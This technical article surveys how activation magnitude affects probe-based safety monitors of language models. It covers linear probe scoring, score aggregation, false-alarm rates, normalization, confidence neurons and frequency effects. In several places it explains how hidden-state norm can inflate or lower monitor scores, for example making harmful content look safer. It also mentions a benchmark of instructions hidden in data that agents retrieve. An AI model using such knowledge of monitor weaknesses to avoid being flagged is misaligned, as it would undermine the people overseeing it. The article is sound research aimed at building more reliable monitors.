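# Activation magnitude as a signal for monitoring language models

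## Norm, direction and the ways monitors read them

Activation magnitude is the size of the numbers that a language model computes internally as it processes text. A monitor scores a model's activity in order to flag it, and several kinds of safety monitor depend on activation magnitude, some by design and others as a side effect of their arithmetic. Whether this dependence helps is an open question. The magnitude may reflect what the text means, such as that a request is dangerous or a problem is hard. It may also reflect a word's frequency or position, or a few coordinates that take extreme values regardless of the text's content. If a monitor's score rises with rare words, it can flag a pharmacist's ordinary vocabulary.

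The question matters in practice because companies now run such monitors on live traffic. They use probes, which are small, usually linear classifiers trained on a model's internal vectors. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that guards Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 against jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards. A linear probe scores every exchange as the model writes, and a slower classifier examines whatever the probe escalates. Over a month in production, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. At Google, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, as described in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. Their findings informed the misuse probes that Google deployed in user-facing versions of Gemini. Fortune (2026)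 reported that Anthropic was deploying probes to flag potential misuse of Claude in real time. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as "Layer 0" of its internal monitoring system.

Much of the appeal of probes is that they need little computation. The monitored model has already computed the vectors, so a probe only has to multiply and add. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on all layers of Gemma 3 27B, a mid-sized open model, takes about 377,000 operations per token. Running even the much smaller Gemma 3 4B as a separate classifier takes roughly 8 billion. A newer reason to use probes is that monitors that read only text may catch less. Lindsey (2026) warns in *Interpretability team priorities update* that more of a model's thinking now happens without appearing in its written reasoning.

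### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a vector, a list of typically several thousand numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from this vector and those of earlier tokens, then adds the update to the vector. This running sum is the residual stream. The vector for one token at one layer is a hidden state, or activation vector, written h. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) read the hidden states at layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B, an open model with 80 layers. A probe that reads one layer has a thousand vectors to score in a conversation of a thousand tokens.

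The norm of a hidden state h, written |h|, is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. Its direction is h/|h|. For example, the vectors (3, 4) and (30, 40) have norms 5 and 50 but the same direction, (0.6, 0.8). Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, add a third quantity, the cosine of the angle between the hidden state and a concept direction. They obtain a concept direction by averaging the hidden states of positive examples, subtracting the average for negative examples and scaling the result to norm 1. The cosine ranges from −1 to 1 and doesn't change when h is multiplied by a positive number, so one can check separately whether a concept shows up in a hidden state's direction or in its norm.

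A few coordinates can account for most of a vector's norm. If one coordinate has the value 190 and the others together have norm 60, the whole vector has a norm of about 199. Researchers distinguish outlier dimensions from massive activations. Outlier dimensions are coordinates that take extreme values for most inputs, so they raise the norm of nearly every token. Massive activations are single very large values that appear in fixed coordinates at only a few tokens. Those tokens have norms far above their neighbours', and one of them can have the largest norm in the text as a result.

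Less extreme differences between coordinates also matter when researchers train a probe. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), the residual stream had 2,560 coordinates with different variances. The usual training method penalizes large weights equally in every coordinate, which favours high-variance coordinates because they need only a small weight to change the score. The researchers therefore standardized the data by centering each coordinate and dividing it by its standard deviation. They stored this scaling with the probe and applied it to new datasets too, because the weights were learned for vectors scaled that way.

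### How magnitude gets into a score

A linear probe has a weight vector w and a constant b, both learned from labelled examples. Its score for a hidden state is

score = w·h + b = |w| |h| cos θ + b,

where θ is the angle between w and h. The term w·h is the raw projection, and the right-hand side shows that it mixes norm and direction. Take two tokens at the same angle to the probe, with a cosine of 0.1, and let |w| = 1 and b = 0. If the first hidden state has norm 20, it scores 2. If the second has norm 200, it scores 20. The two vectors agree equally well with the direction that the probe has learned, yet one score is ten times the other.

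The threshold determines whether the gap affects which tokens are flagged. A monitor with threshold t flags a token when |h| cos θ exceeds (t − b)/|w|. If t equals b, the right side is zero, so only the sign of the cosine matters. Operators who want few false alarms will usually set t above b. With t = 10 in the example, a token at cosine 0.1 is flagged only if its norm is above 100, and a token of norm 20 needs a cosine above 0.5. When the cosine is negative, a larger norm lowers the score. At a cosine of −0.1, the larger hidden state scores −20 and looks safer than the smaller one, which scores −2. Training can reduce the weight that w gives to coordinates that inflate the norm, but no choice of w and b is equivalent to dividing each hidden state by |h|.

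Much of the published work on monitoring uses raw projections. McKenzie and colleagues take the residual stream from before the layer norm, the step that rescales a vector before the next part of the model reads it, so their probes receive the full magnitude. The basic linear probe of Kramár and colleagues multiplies the hidden state directly by a weight vector. Cunningham and colleagues join the hidden states of all layers into one long vector, and their formula does not divide by the norm. In the joined vector, weights of equal size affect the score most in the layers with the largest values.

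Some methods use the norm itself, without a probe. *The Tell-Tale Norm* (2026) proposes the norm of the hidden state as a training-free signal of where a model's reasoning is most critical. It argues that some tokens are decisive for a correct continuation, and that the model must separate the candidates for the next token more sharply there, which produces larger norms. The paper also found that norm statistics varied with both the difficulty and the subject of a task, and it concludes that the norm does not completely describe reasoning. This matters for monitoring because a norm threshold chosen on algebra problems could mean something else on history questions.

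Magnitude also enters when a monitor measures how far a hidden state lies from a reference set, usually a collection of ordinary text, and treats distant states as suspicious. Let μ be the average of the reference set. The squared distance is

|h − μ|² = |h|² + |μ|² − 2 h·μ,

which grows with the norm once |h| is large. Suppose μ has norm 20. A hidden state that points exactly the same way but has norm 200 lies 180 away from it. One of norm 20 that points at a right angle to μ lies only about 28 away. By this measure the vector with the typical direction is the stranger of the two. Refined versions scale each direction by its variance in the reference set before measuring, and this changes how much the norm counts, though the distance still grows as a hidden state moves outward along its own direction.

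### From token scores to one verdict

Probes score tokens, while operators act on requests or conversations, so a monitor has to combine many scores into one. The simplest options are to take the last token's score, the mean over all tokens, or the maximum. These respond differently to large norms. Suppose four tokens all have cosine 0.1, three with norm 20 and one with norm 200, again with |w| = 1 and b = 0. Their scores are 2, 2, 2 and 20. The mean is 6.5, the maximum is 20, and the last-token score is 20 if the large token comes last and 2 otherwise. The mean weights each token's cosine by its norm, so if the large token's cosine were −0.1 instead, the mean would fall to −3.5, even though the other three cosines would still be positive.

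McKenzie and colleagues compared several of these rules for detecting high-stakes conversations, such as requests for medical or financial advice. The mean did well, as did two weighted averages, one weighted by the probe's own scores and the other by a second learned function. The last token consistently did poorly, and the researchers suggest that the stakes of a conversation often depend on all of its tokens. The maximum came close to the best rules on a set of medical dialogues, perhaps because specific words in those dialogues reveal the stakes.

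Cunningham and colleagues worried that a spuriously high activation on a single token could flag a whole sequence. They average the score over 16 consecutive tokens during training and use a running average in operation. The running average that Kramár and colleagues describe gives half the weight to each new token and half to everything before it, and the monitor then takes the highest value reached. A single score of 20 among 2s raises a 16-token mean to about 3.1 but raises this running average to 11. Smoothing therefore reduces the effect of one oversized hidden state, but the size of the reduction depends heavily on the averaging method.

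A monitor can also combine the vectors before a probe scores them. In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) trained probes on a version of ChatGPT-4o, using either the last token's hidden state or the highest value that each coordinate reached anywhere in the text. With the second method, a positive massive activation at a single token sets its coordinate's value for the entire text. They also tried dividing every hidden state by its norm and averaging the results, which did substantially worse than using the last token. This comparison changed both the pooling and the scaling, so it does not establish whether discarding the norm caused the worse performance.

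### Ranking and false alarms

Researchers most often summarize a detector by its AUROC, the area under the receiver-operating-characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The false-positive rate is the share of negative cases that score above a given threshold. For example, if three harmful requests score 9, 7 and 4 and three harmless ones score 6, 3 and 1, the harmful request scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89. A threshold of 5 catches two of the three harmful requests and flags one of the three harmless ones, so the false-positive rate is 33%.

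A change in norm can increase false positives at a fixed threshold without changing the AUROC. If every hidden state in a new kind of text has twice the norm and b = 0, all six scores double. Their order stays the same, so the AUROC is still 0.89. But the harmless requests now score 12, 6 and 2, so a threshold of 5 flags two of them instead of one. An evaluation that reports AUROC separately for each dataset will not show this. If norms change by different amounts across tokens, the ranking can change too.

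Even without such a shift, a high AUROC is weak evidence that a monitor will be usable as an alarm. The best type of probe in McKenzie and colleagues' study had a mean AUROC above 0.95 on the development datasets, but at a false-positive rate of 1% their best probe detected only 43% of high-stakes cases. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) reports a larger gap on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the data that an AI agent retrieves. One monitor had an AUROC of 0.922 but caught none of 38 positive cases at the threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms. The test had two fewer cases than the minimum Gao set in advance, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

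False alarms also accumulate. If a monitor has ten independent chances to raise a false alarm on a harmless task, each with a 5% probability, Gao calculates a 40% chance of at least one. Gao was describing repeated attempts at a task, but taking the maximum over tokens creates the same problem. Neighbouring tokens are far from independent, which probably makes the rise less steep, but a long text has many tokens.

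### What a trustworthy signal has to do

One condition for trusting a magnitude signal as a monitor is that it tracks the property of interest. The score must still separate harmful from harmless text, or true from false text, when the two groups match in word frequency, position and length. An AUROC computed on groups that differ in all three cannot show this.

An activation signal also has to add something to signals that take less computation. Word counts and token positions take almost none, and the model already produces output probabilities with every token. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports that output confidence matched or beat activation probes at detecting hallucinations in every model above 410 million parameters, though probes can raise a flag before the model has written anything. Gao points out that a model's activations are a fixed function of its input, so they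 cannot contain information absent from the complete input. Their advantage has to come from making that information easier to extract. Probes can have this advantage in practice. In Cunningham and colleagues' tests on jailbreak attempts, a probe's scores agreed less with an external classifier's scores than two external classifiers' scores agreed with each other, and combining the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone.

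Finally, the threshold's false-alarm rate has to stay the same when users bring longer documents or new subjects. On AgentDojo, Gao set thresholds for 10% false alarms and measured rates of 18.7% to 20.0% on the test cases. Setting the threshold with more data reduces only chance error. Gao calculates that certifying a 5% false-alarm rate with 95% confidence takes at least 59 independent harmless cases, and the certification holds only if later cases come from the same distribution.

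## What theory says the norm can encode

A probe on the residual stream receives each hidden state at its full norm. In most current models, the attention and MLP (multilayer perceptron) sublayers instead compute their updates from a normalized copy, so the norm can influence later computation only indirectly. The larger the norm, the less an update of a given size can turn the hidden state. A large component along one direction also makes all the others smaller once the model normalizes the vector. Older theory on word vectors, which represent words outside any context, derives what their norms encode from the way researchers train them.

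### What LayerNorm and RMSNorm remove

RMSNorm, introduced in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019), divides a hidden state by the root mean square of its coordinates:

RMSNorm(h) = γ ⊙ h / RMS(h), with RMS(h) = √((h₁² + … + h_d²)/d) = |h|/√d.

Here d is the number of coordinates, γ is a learned list of scaling factors, one per coordinate, and ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. The older LayerNorm, from *Layer Normalization* (2016), also subtracts a mean and adds learned offsets β:

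LayerNorm(h) = γ ⊙ (h − m)/s + β,

where m is the average of the coordinates of h and s is their standard deviation. This m is a single number computed within one vector, so subtracting it is not the same as centering, which subtracts the average hidden state of many tokens.

Multiplying h by 10 also multiplies RMS(h), m and s by 10, so the factor cancels in the normalization. For example, (3, 4) has a root mean square of 3.54 and (30, 40) has one of 35.4, but dividing each vector by its root mean square gives (0.85, 1.13). A sublayer therefore receives the same input from h and from 10h. In practice, a tiny constant in the denominator, which prevents division by zero, makes the cancellation very slightly inexact. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) describes this geometrically, with every output lying on one ellipsoid whatever the norm of the input. The ellipsoid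 is a stretched sphere whose shape depends only on trained parameters.

The normalized copy goes only to the sublayer. The model adds the resulting update to the original, unnormalized hidden state, so normalization does not remove the norm from the residual stream. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) reports that in this design a coordinate can grow very large without much altering what the next layer computes. A model could therefore double the norm at some tokens with little immediate effect on its output, which is a reason to doubt that the norm must track content.

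### Why large hidden states are hard to turn

A given update turns a hidden state less when the state's norm is large, so later layers have less effect on its direction. If a layer adds the update (1, 0) to the hidden state (3, 4), the result is (4, 4), and the direction turns by about 8 degrees. If it adds the same update to (30, 40), the result is (31, 40), and the direction turns by only about 1 degree. The sublayer would produce the same update in both cases because its input is the same. In general, if u is the component of the update along the hidden state h, and v is the length of the component at a right angle to it, the tangent of the turning angle is v/(|h| + u).

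Changing the hidden state's direction tends to get harder in later layers because the norm of the residual stream grows. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) explains that even an update at a right angle to the hidden state increases its squared norm, and only updates that consistently point backwards would offset the growth. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) calculates that if L layers each add an independent random vector of norm 1, the expected squared norm of the sum is L, so its norm is about √L. A right-angled update of norm 1 would therefore turn the hidden state by 27 degrees after four such additions, but by only 7 degrees after 64, when the norm is about 8. To overwrite the hidden state at that point, a layer must write a vector of norm 8 or so.

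Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured the size of each update relative to the hidden state in Llama 3.1 70B, using ten grade-school mathematics problems. The ratio stayed fairly steady through the first half of the model, dropped sharply near the middle and rose again only in the last few layers. Larger weights in later layers could in principle have prevented the drop, but most training includes weight decay, which penalizes large weights. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) found a similar decline in Qwen, Phi and Llama models. Later updates in those models also pointed increasingly along the residual stream, so they changed its direction even less. These results don't show that the norm causes the decline, since later layers may simply have less left to change. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half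 of the network mostly refines the prediction for the current token.

The strength of the resistance depends on the architecture. *LayerRoPE* (2026) lists several designs that limit it. LayerNorm Scaling multiplies the normalized input of layer ℓ by 1/√(ℓ+1), and Peri-Norm normalizes each block's output before adding it to the residual stream. In experiments from *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, standard models reached norms up to 120 times those of a design built to remove the dependence on norm. A norm threshold chosen for one model therefore has no obvious meaning in another. Within one model, a large norm suggests that the current direction will persist through the next few layers, whether that direction represents something important, such as a dangerous request, or something minor, such as a comma.

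### How a larger norm can lower confidence

After the last layer, the model normalizes the hidden state once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which produces a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. A neuron is one entry in an MLP's internal vector, and when active it adds a multiple of its own fixed output vector to the residual stream. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) showed how some neurons, called entropy neurons or confidence neurons, act through the final normalization to make a prediction less certain.

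The mechanism depends on directions in the hidden state that the unembedding matrix maps to nearly zero, so they have almost no effect on any logit. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with 768-dimensional hidden states and 50,257 logits, has about a dozen such directions. Confidence neurons write almost entirely along them. Their output barely affects the logits directly, but it increases the norm of the hidden state, so the final LayerNorm divides by a larger number. This shrinks the rest of the vector and the gaps between logits, which makes the probabilities more even but hardly changes the ranking of the tokens.

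Suppose that only two tokens are plausible. The final hidden state has norm 10 and lies entirely along directions that affect the logits, and the top token's logit leads by 4. Its probability is 1/(1 + e⁻⁴), or 98%. Confidence neurons then add a vector of norm 17.3 along a direction that the unembedding matrix maps to zero. The total norm becomes √(10² + 17.3²) = 20, so after normalization the original part is half as large as it would be without the added vector. The lead falls from 4 to 2, and the top token's probability falls to 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 88%.

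Doubling every coordinate would also have raised the norm from 10 to 20, but the probability would have stayed at 98%. So the norm just before the output has no fixed relation to confidence. *The Tell-Tale Norm* links larger norms to sharper separation of the candidates, but for confidence neurons, a larger norm goes with weaker separation.

Stolfo and colleagues tested the mechanism by replacing each neuron's activation with its average, once letting the LayerNorm denominator change and once holding it fixed. For 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 Small, the change in the model's loss (its prediction error) did not differ significantly between the two conditions. For six confidence neurons, holding the denominator fixed removed a large part of the effect on loss. The final normalization accounted for around 80% of the effect of such neurons in GPT-2, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but around 40%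 in Pythia and Gemma.

The neurons become active, for example, when text repeats. The researchers gave GPT-2 Small 100-token passages, each followed by a copy of itself, and the model became much more certain in the second copy. When they stopped one confidence neuron from rising above its average in the first copy, the entropy of the predictions, a measure of how evenly the probabilities are spread, fell by up to a further 70%. The neuron seems to act as a hedge, because it slightly worsens correct predictions but limits the loss when the model is confidently wrong, such as when it expected "otherapy" after "Mes" in an ordinary web text. Repetition alone may therefore raise the score of a monitor that reads the norm near the output.

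*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) removed the normalization from GPT-2 models by fine-tuning them while replacing each token's own standard deviation with a fixed average, one LayerNorm at a time. Loss increased only slightly. When the researchers replaced the activations of GPT-2 Medium's three strongest confidence neurons with their averages, loss rose in the original model but did not change in the version without LayerNorm. Ordinary fine-tuning also weakened the neurons but did not disable them.

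The altered model was also overconfident, and the average entropy of its predictions fell from 2.86 to 2.53. Baroni and colleagues think the increase in confidence is too large for the neurons alone to explain, and suggest that other components may handle the more variable inputs badly. The neurons also don't explain every difference in confidence between models. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found largely the same confidence neurons, with very similar properties, in base models and in versions trained further to follow instructions, even though the two differ in confidence.

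### Rescaling in the middle layers

Confidence neurons act just before the output, while many probes read middle layers. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) propose in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* that outlier dimensions play a similar role in those layers. They found such dimensions in Qwen3-235B, Qwen3-Next, GPT-OSS and DeepSeek-V3. In models that use them for rescaling, the learned factor γ for an outlier dimension is far below average, for instance 0.006 when the mean is 1. The extreme value then adds little to the sublayer's input but still counts in full in RMSNorm's denominator. In the earlier example, where one coordinate of 190 raises the norm from 60 to 199, the other coordinates reach the sublayer at about 30% of the size they would otherwise have.

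Qiu and colleagues tested this by training 2-billion-parameter models. Activations in the standard version peaked at about 6,000. When they replaced normalization with a function that treats every coordinate separately, so one coordinate could no longer rescale the rest, the peak fell to 73. The final loss rose from 1.964 to 2.216, though that model also needed a much lower learning rate to train at all. Training failed when they kept normalization but capped activations at 100. In models with a modified attention mechanism, they added a small learned gate after RMSNorm, which let the model rescale its inputs without extreme values. The peak fell from 2,800 to 430, and the loss improved slightly.

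The gate experiment is the best evidence that the outliers serve to rescale, because adding another way to rescale shrank them without hurting performance. If this explanation is right, much of the norm in middle layers serves the same purpose. The amount of rescaling could still vary between texts, so the norm might carry some information about them. But Qiu and colleagues take the outliers' persistence across inputs as a sign that they do not pass on features of the text.

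### Neurons that follow token frequency

Stolfo and colleagues also found token frequency neurons, which change confidence without relying on the norm. When a language model is very unsure of the next token, a reasonable fallback is to predict each token in proportion to how common it is. The researchers studied this in Pythia 410M because its training text is public, so they could count the tokens. As the model became less certain, its predictions moved closer to the token frequency distribution.

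To find the neurons responsible, the researchers built a frequency direction in logit space by taking the logarithm of each token's frequency and subtracting the average. They then replaced each neuron's activation with its average, with and without holding the logits constant along that direction. For some neurons, much of the effect disappeared when the logits were held constant. One of these neurons suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones, which pushes the predictions towards the frequency distribution because the model on average overpredicts common tokens.

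These neurons matter for monitoring because they write frequency information into the direction of the hidden state, so dividing by the norm does not remove it. This information is about the frequency of the tokens the model might produce next, which can differ greatly from the frequency of the token it has just read. For example, a rare surname may be followed by a comma, a common token.

### Word vectors and information gain

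The most explicit theory of what a norm means comes from word vectors. The skip-gram method with negative sampling, published in 2013, gives each word w a vector u_w and each context word w′ another vector v_w′. It trains them so that the dot product u_w·v_w′ distinguishes real neighbours in a text from randomly drawn pairs. Oyama, Yokoi and Shimodaira (2023), in *Norm of Word Embedding Encodes Information Gain*, proved that, under certain assumptions, the squared norm of a word's vector reflects how much the word reveals about its neighbours. They measure this by the information gain,

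KL(w) = Σ p(w′|w) log [p(w′|w)/p(w′)],

where p(w′) is the overall frequency of w′, p(w′|w) is its frequency near w, and the sum runs over all context words. Imagine a language with two context words, each making up half of all text. A word that occurs equally often near both has an information gain of 0. If its neighbours are 90% one word and 10% the other, the gain is 0.9 log 1.8 + 0.1 log 0.2 = 0.37. In the researchers' corpus of 17 million words, "the" scored 0.04 and "stenella", a genus of dolphins, scored 10.24.

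The proof first assumes perfect training. In that case p(w′|w) is proportional to a fixed function of w′ multiplied by the exponential of u_w·v_w′. Distributions of this form have a convenient property: when two of them are close, the KL divergence between them is about half the squared distance between their vectors, provided that one measures distance with a matrix G, the covariance of the context vectors. The second assumption is that some vector u₀ represents the overall word frequencies. Oyama and colleagues show that the frequency-weighted average ū of all word vectors can stand in for it. The result is

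2 KL(w) ≈ |G^½ (u_w − ū)|².

The theorem applies to a centered vector after a linear transformation similar to whitening, not to the raw norm. In the experiments, the raw squared norm also followed information gain closely. For words that occurred more than 1,000 times, a straight line accounted for 83% of the variation (R² = 0.83). The logarithm of word frequency accounted for only about 40%. On a Wikipedia corpus, the relation appeared after 100 training passes through the data but not after 10.

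Word frequency still distorts the norm, because a rare word has few observed neighbours and its measured information gain is too high by chance. When Oyama and colleagues shuffled the corpus, which destroys every real association, rare words still scored high. They corrected the norms by subtracting a low baseline value for words of similar frequency. This raised the squared norm's AUROC for separating proper nouns from verbs from 0.656 to 0.842, which suggests that frequency had hidden much of the other information in the norm.

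The same mathematics applies to the output layer of a language model, because softmax probabilities have the same exponential form. The hidden state replaces u_w, and information gain becomes the divergence between the model's prediction at that token and the overall distribution of tokens. In tests on 2,000 sentences, the fit was much weaker. The raw squared norm accounted for 56% of the variation in information gain in RoBERTa, 18% in BERT, 11% in Llama 2 and 5% in GPT-2. The transformation the theorem calls for improved the fit to 43% in GPT-2 and slightly in Llama 2, but worsened it in RoBERTa and BERT. Oyama and colleagues consider the relation approximately linear overall, which seems too strong a claim for Llama 2.

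There are mathematical reasons to expect a poor fit. The approximation holds for distributions that are close together, and a confident prediction is far from the average one. In a model with a final RMSNorm, every token's vector is also rescaled to norm √d and then multiplied by the learned factors γ before it reaches the unembedding matrix. Any information gain must then appear in the vector's direction, while a probe on the residual stream measures the norm before rescaling, which the theorem does not describe. The apparent conflict with confidence neurons also disappears, because the matrix G gives almost no weight to directions that the unembedding matrix ignores, whereas the raw norm counts them in full. The theorem applies even less to the middle layers, since the model does not convert those hidden states directly into probabilities.

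### Two opposite predictions about frequency

Whether a norm should rise or fall with word frequency depends on how the model accounts for common words. Yokoi, Kurita and colleagues (2024), in *Zipfian Whitening*, compare two ways of predicting a word w from a context vector c. One makes the probability of w proportional to exp(w·c), where w in the exponent is the word's vector. Everything about the word's frequency must then come from that vector. The word "the" is over a million times as common as "isotropy", so its vector has to give high dot products across a great many contexts. The resulting approximation is

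|w|² ≈ 2d log p(w) + constant,

so common words have larger norms. The other model makes the probability proportional to p(w) exp(w·c), which supplies the frequency separately. The vector for "the" can now be close to zero, since a dot product of zero already gives roughly the right probability. A word needs a large vector only if its probability changes a lot from one context to another. The squared norm, measured with a suitable matrix, is then about twice the information gain, and it tends to fall as frequency rises.

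Yokoi and colleagues place skip-gram with negative sampling in the second family, because it samples its random comparison words by frequency. Language models trained with the usual softmax loss belong to the first, and the researchers report that the norms of these models' word vectors do tend to rise with frequency. Their correction, Zipfian whitening, uses real word frequencies to move vectors towards the second family.

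The first prediction requires a very large vocabulary and context vectors that all have norm 1. The second requires that the vectors be centered and that each word have the same vector whether it is being predicted or serving as context. It also ignores all terms beyond the second order. Yokoi and colleagues add that the logical relation between whitening and the two models is still unclear.

Neither prediction transfers directly to the hidden states that a monitor reads. Both concern the vector of a word to be predicted, while a transformer's final hidden state corresponds to the context c. The first derivation fixes the norm of c in advance, so it can't be used to predict how that norm varies. The one direct connection is in models that use the same matrix for input and output words, where each input token's vector is also an output vector. The residual stream in these models starts with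 whatever relation training has produced between norm and word frequency. Later layers add updates that neither derivation describes, and these could preserve, cancel or reverse that relation.

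## Measurements of norm against word frequency

### BERT's input table and final layer

In BERT, a 2018 model that predicts masked words from the text on both sides, the norms of the vectors that enter the first layer depend strongly on word frequency. *On the Sentence Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) ranked the words in BERT's input table by their frequency in Wikipedia. The mean norm was 0.95 for the 100 most common words, 1.04 for the next 400, 1.22 for ranks 500 to 5,000 and 1.45 for rarer words. *Learning to Remove* (Liang, Cao and colleagues, 2021) found a correlation of about −0.7 between norm and log word count in BERT-base and the larger BERT-large, so log frequency accounts for about half of the variation in norm.

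BERT uses the same table to score its output words, so the softmax theory that Yokoi and colleagues describe predicts larger norms for common words, but in measurements rare words have the larger norms. Liang and colleagues attribute this to how training moves the vectors. Each step pulls the correct word's vector towards the current hidden state and pushes all other words' vectors away from it. A rare word is almost never the correct one, so training mostly pushes its vector away, in much the same direction as other rare words' vectors. This produces a large shift common to the whole table. In BERT-base, the average of all word vectors has a norm of 0.94, while single vectors have an average norm of 1.40. The softmax derivation does not model this shift, which may be why its prediction fails here.

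Later layers can change the relation. In *Solving Cosine Similarity Underestimation between High Frequency Words by L2 Norm Discounting*, Wannasuphoprasit, Zhou and Bollegala (2023) averaged each word's hidden states from BERT-base's final layer over all its contexts in BookCorpus, a large collection of books. They then compared the norm of the average with the word's log frequency. This time the correlation was positive, at 0.17 for 1,466 stop words, such as "the" and "of", and 0.38 for 997,425 other words. Log frequency therefore accounted for about 3% and 14% of the variation in norm.

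If frequent words have larger norms, a norm threshold would tend to flag ordinary prose instead of technical vocabulary. But the two BERT studies measured different vectors. Liang and colleagues used one fixed vector per word, before any layer had acted on it, while Wannasuphoprasit and colleagues used an average of many final-layer vectors. A monitor instead receives the hidden state of one token in one context.

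### Splitting the squared norm into mean and spread

The norm of an average can differ greatly from the norms of the vectors that go into it. Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024), in *Norm of Mean Contextualized Embeddings Determines their Variance*, separate the two with a standard identity from statistics. For all the hidden states h of one token, with average μ, let

Q = average of |h|², M = |μ|², V = average of |h − μ|².

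The mean squared norm of a token's hidden states (Q) equals the squared norm of their average (M) plus their mean squared distance from that average (V), so Q = M + V. Suppose one token occurs twice, with hidden states (3, 4) and (5, 0), and another occurs twice, with hidden states (5, 0) and (−3, 4). All four states have norm 5, so Q = 25 for both tokens. The first token's average is (4, 2), which gives M = 20 and V = 5. The second token's average is (1, 2), which gives M = 5 and V = 20. The norm of the average is twice as large for the first token, but a norm monitor would give every occurrence of both tokens the same score.

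Yamagiwa and Shimodaira measured the three quantities in two sizes each of BERT, RoBERTa (a retrained version of BERT) and GPT-2. They used 739,106 sentences from BookCorpus, which gave about 12 million hidden states per model. In layer 6 of BERT-base, "once" had Q = 494, M = 240 and V = 254, while "winked" had Q = 486, M = 405 and V = 81. The word "once" appears in many kinds of sentence, so its hidden states spread widely and partly cancel in the average.

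Across tokens in that layer, M fell, V rose, and Q hardly changed as log frequency increased. The word "his" occurred 94,718 times in the sample and "wisconsin" only 10 times, but their Q values of 441 and 489 correspond to typical norms of 21.0 and 22.1, a difference of 5%. Small samples inflate M somewhat, because an average of few vectors retains some random spread. For "wisconsin" the excess is only about 10 out of 402, far too little to explain the trend.

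Q is flat largely because of BERT's design. BERT and RoBERTa apply LayerNorm after adding each update, so the hidden state itself has just been normalized. Yamagiwa and Shimodaira show that, under simplifying assumptions, Q is then close to |γ|² + |β|² for every token, where γ and β are the LayerNorm's learned factors and offsets. GPT-2 and most current models instead normalize only the copy of the hidden state that a sublayer reads, so the hidden state's own norm can vary.

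In the middle layer of RoBERTa-large, V fell by almost exactly one unit for each unit that M rose, so their sum stayed nearly constant. In GPT-2, V fell by at most about 0.2 units per unit of M, and Q differed more between tokens. M still tended to fall with word frequency and V to rise, but the slope of Q against log frequency increased with depth. GPT-2's results are therefore more relevant than BERT's to a probe on a current model's residual stream, although the larger GPT-2 model in the study has only 345 million parameters.

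### Why the studies disagree

Yamagiwa and Shimodaira found that M generally fell with frequency at every layer, including BERT's last. Wannasuphoprasit and colleagues found that the norm of the average rose with frequency at that last layer. One difference is that Yamagiwa and Shimodaira measured tokens, while Wannasuphoprasit and colleagues measured words. BERT's vocabulary has only about 30,000 tokens, so it must have split at least 97% of the latter's 997,425 ordinary words into pieces.

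Yamagiwa and Shimodaira confirmed in a separate test that averaging the vectors for a word's pieces makes the norm smaller. Rare words tend to have more pieces, so averaging could by itself produce a positive correlation between norm and frequency. However, the effect was strongest in early layers, and they judged it relatively small in the final layer.

The other possible difference is the order of averaging. Wannasuphoprasit and colleagues' formula averages the vectors and then takes the norm, but Yamagiwa and Shimodaira describe the same study as averaging the norms of individual hidden states. If that description is right, the study measured something closer to Q, whose slope increased in later layers, and the results mostly agree. But Yamagiwa and Shimodaira also describe Liang and colleagues' result as a final-layer measurement, though it comes from the input table.

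### Frequency in the direction

The identity also helps explain why frequency affects cosine similarity. If all hidden states of a token have about the same norm, the average cosine between two independent occurrences is roughly M/Q, which is 0.49 for "once" and 0.83 for "winked". *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (2022) found that frequent words had lower cosines even after accounting for how similar people judged the words to be. Frequency alone explained 12% of the variation for two occurrences of the same word and 6% for occurrences of different words.

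Wannasuphoprasit and colleagues attribute the low cosine similarities to the larger norms of common words. But cosine similarity does not depend on the norm, so a larger norm cannot by itself lower it. The wider spread of common tokens is a better explanation. Because of this spread, dividing each hidden state by its norm leaves some information about frequency in the direction.

### Outlier dimensions in BERT and RoBERTa

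Single coordinates can vary with word frequency even where the whole norm barely changes. In *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022) examined coordinates 308 and 381 in BERT-base and 77 and 588 in RoBERTa-base. They selected coordinates whose LayerNorm parameters were unusually large across layers and whose removal hurt performance at least five times as much as usual on a test of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Removing both coordinates from BERT lowered its accuracy on this test from 84.5% to 58.4%, while removing two random coordinates left it at 84.5%.

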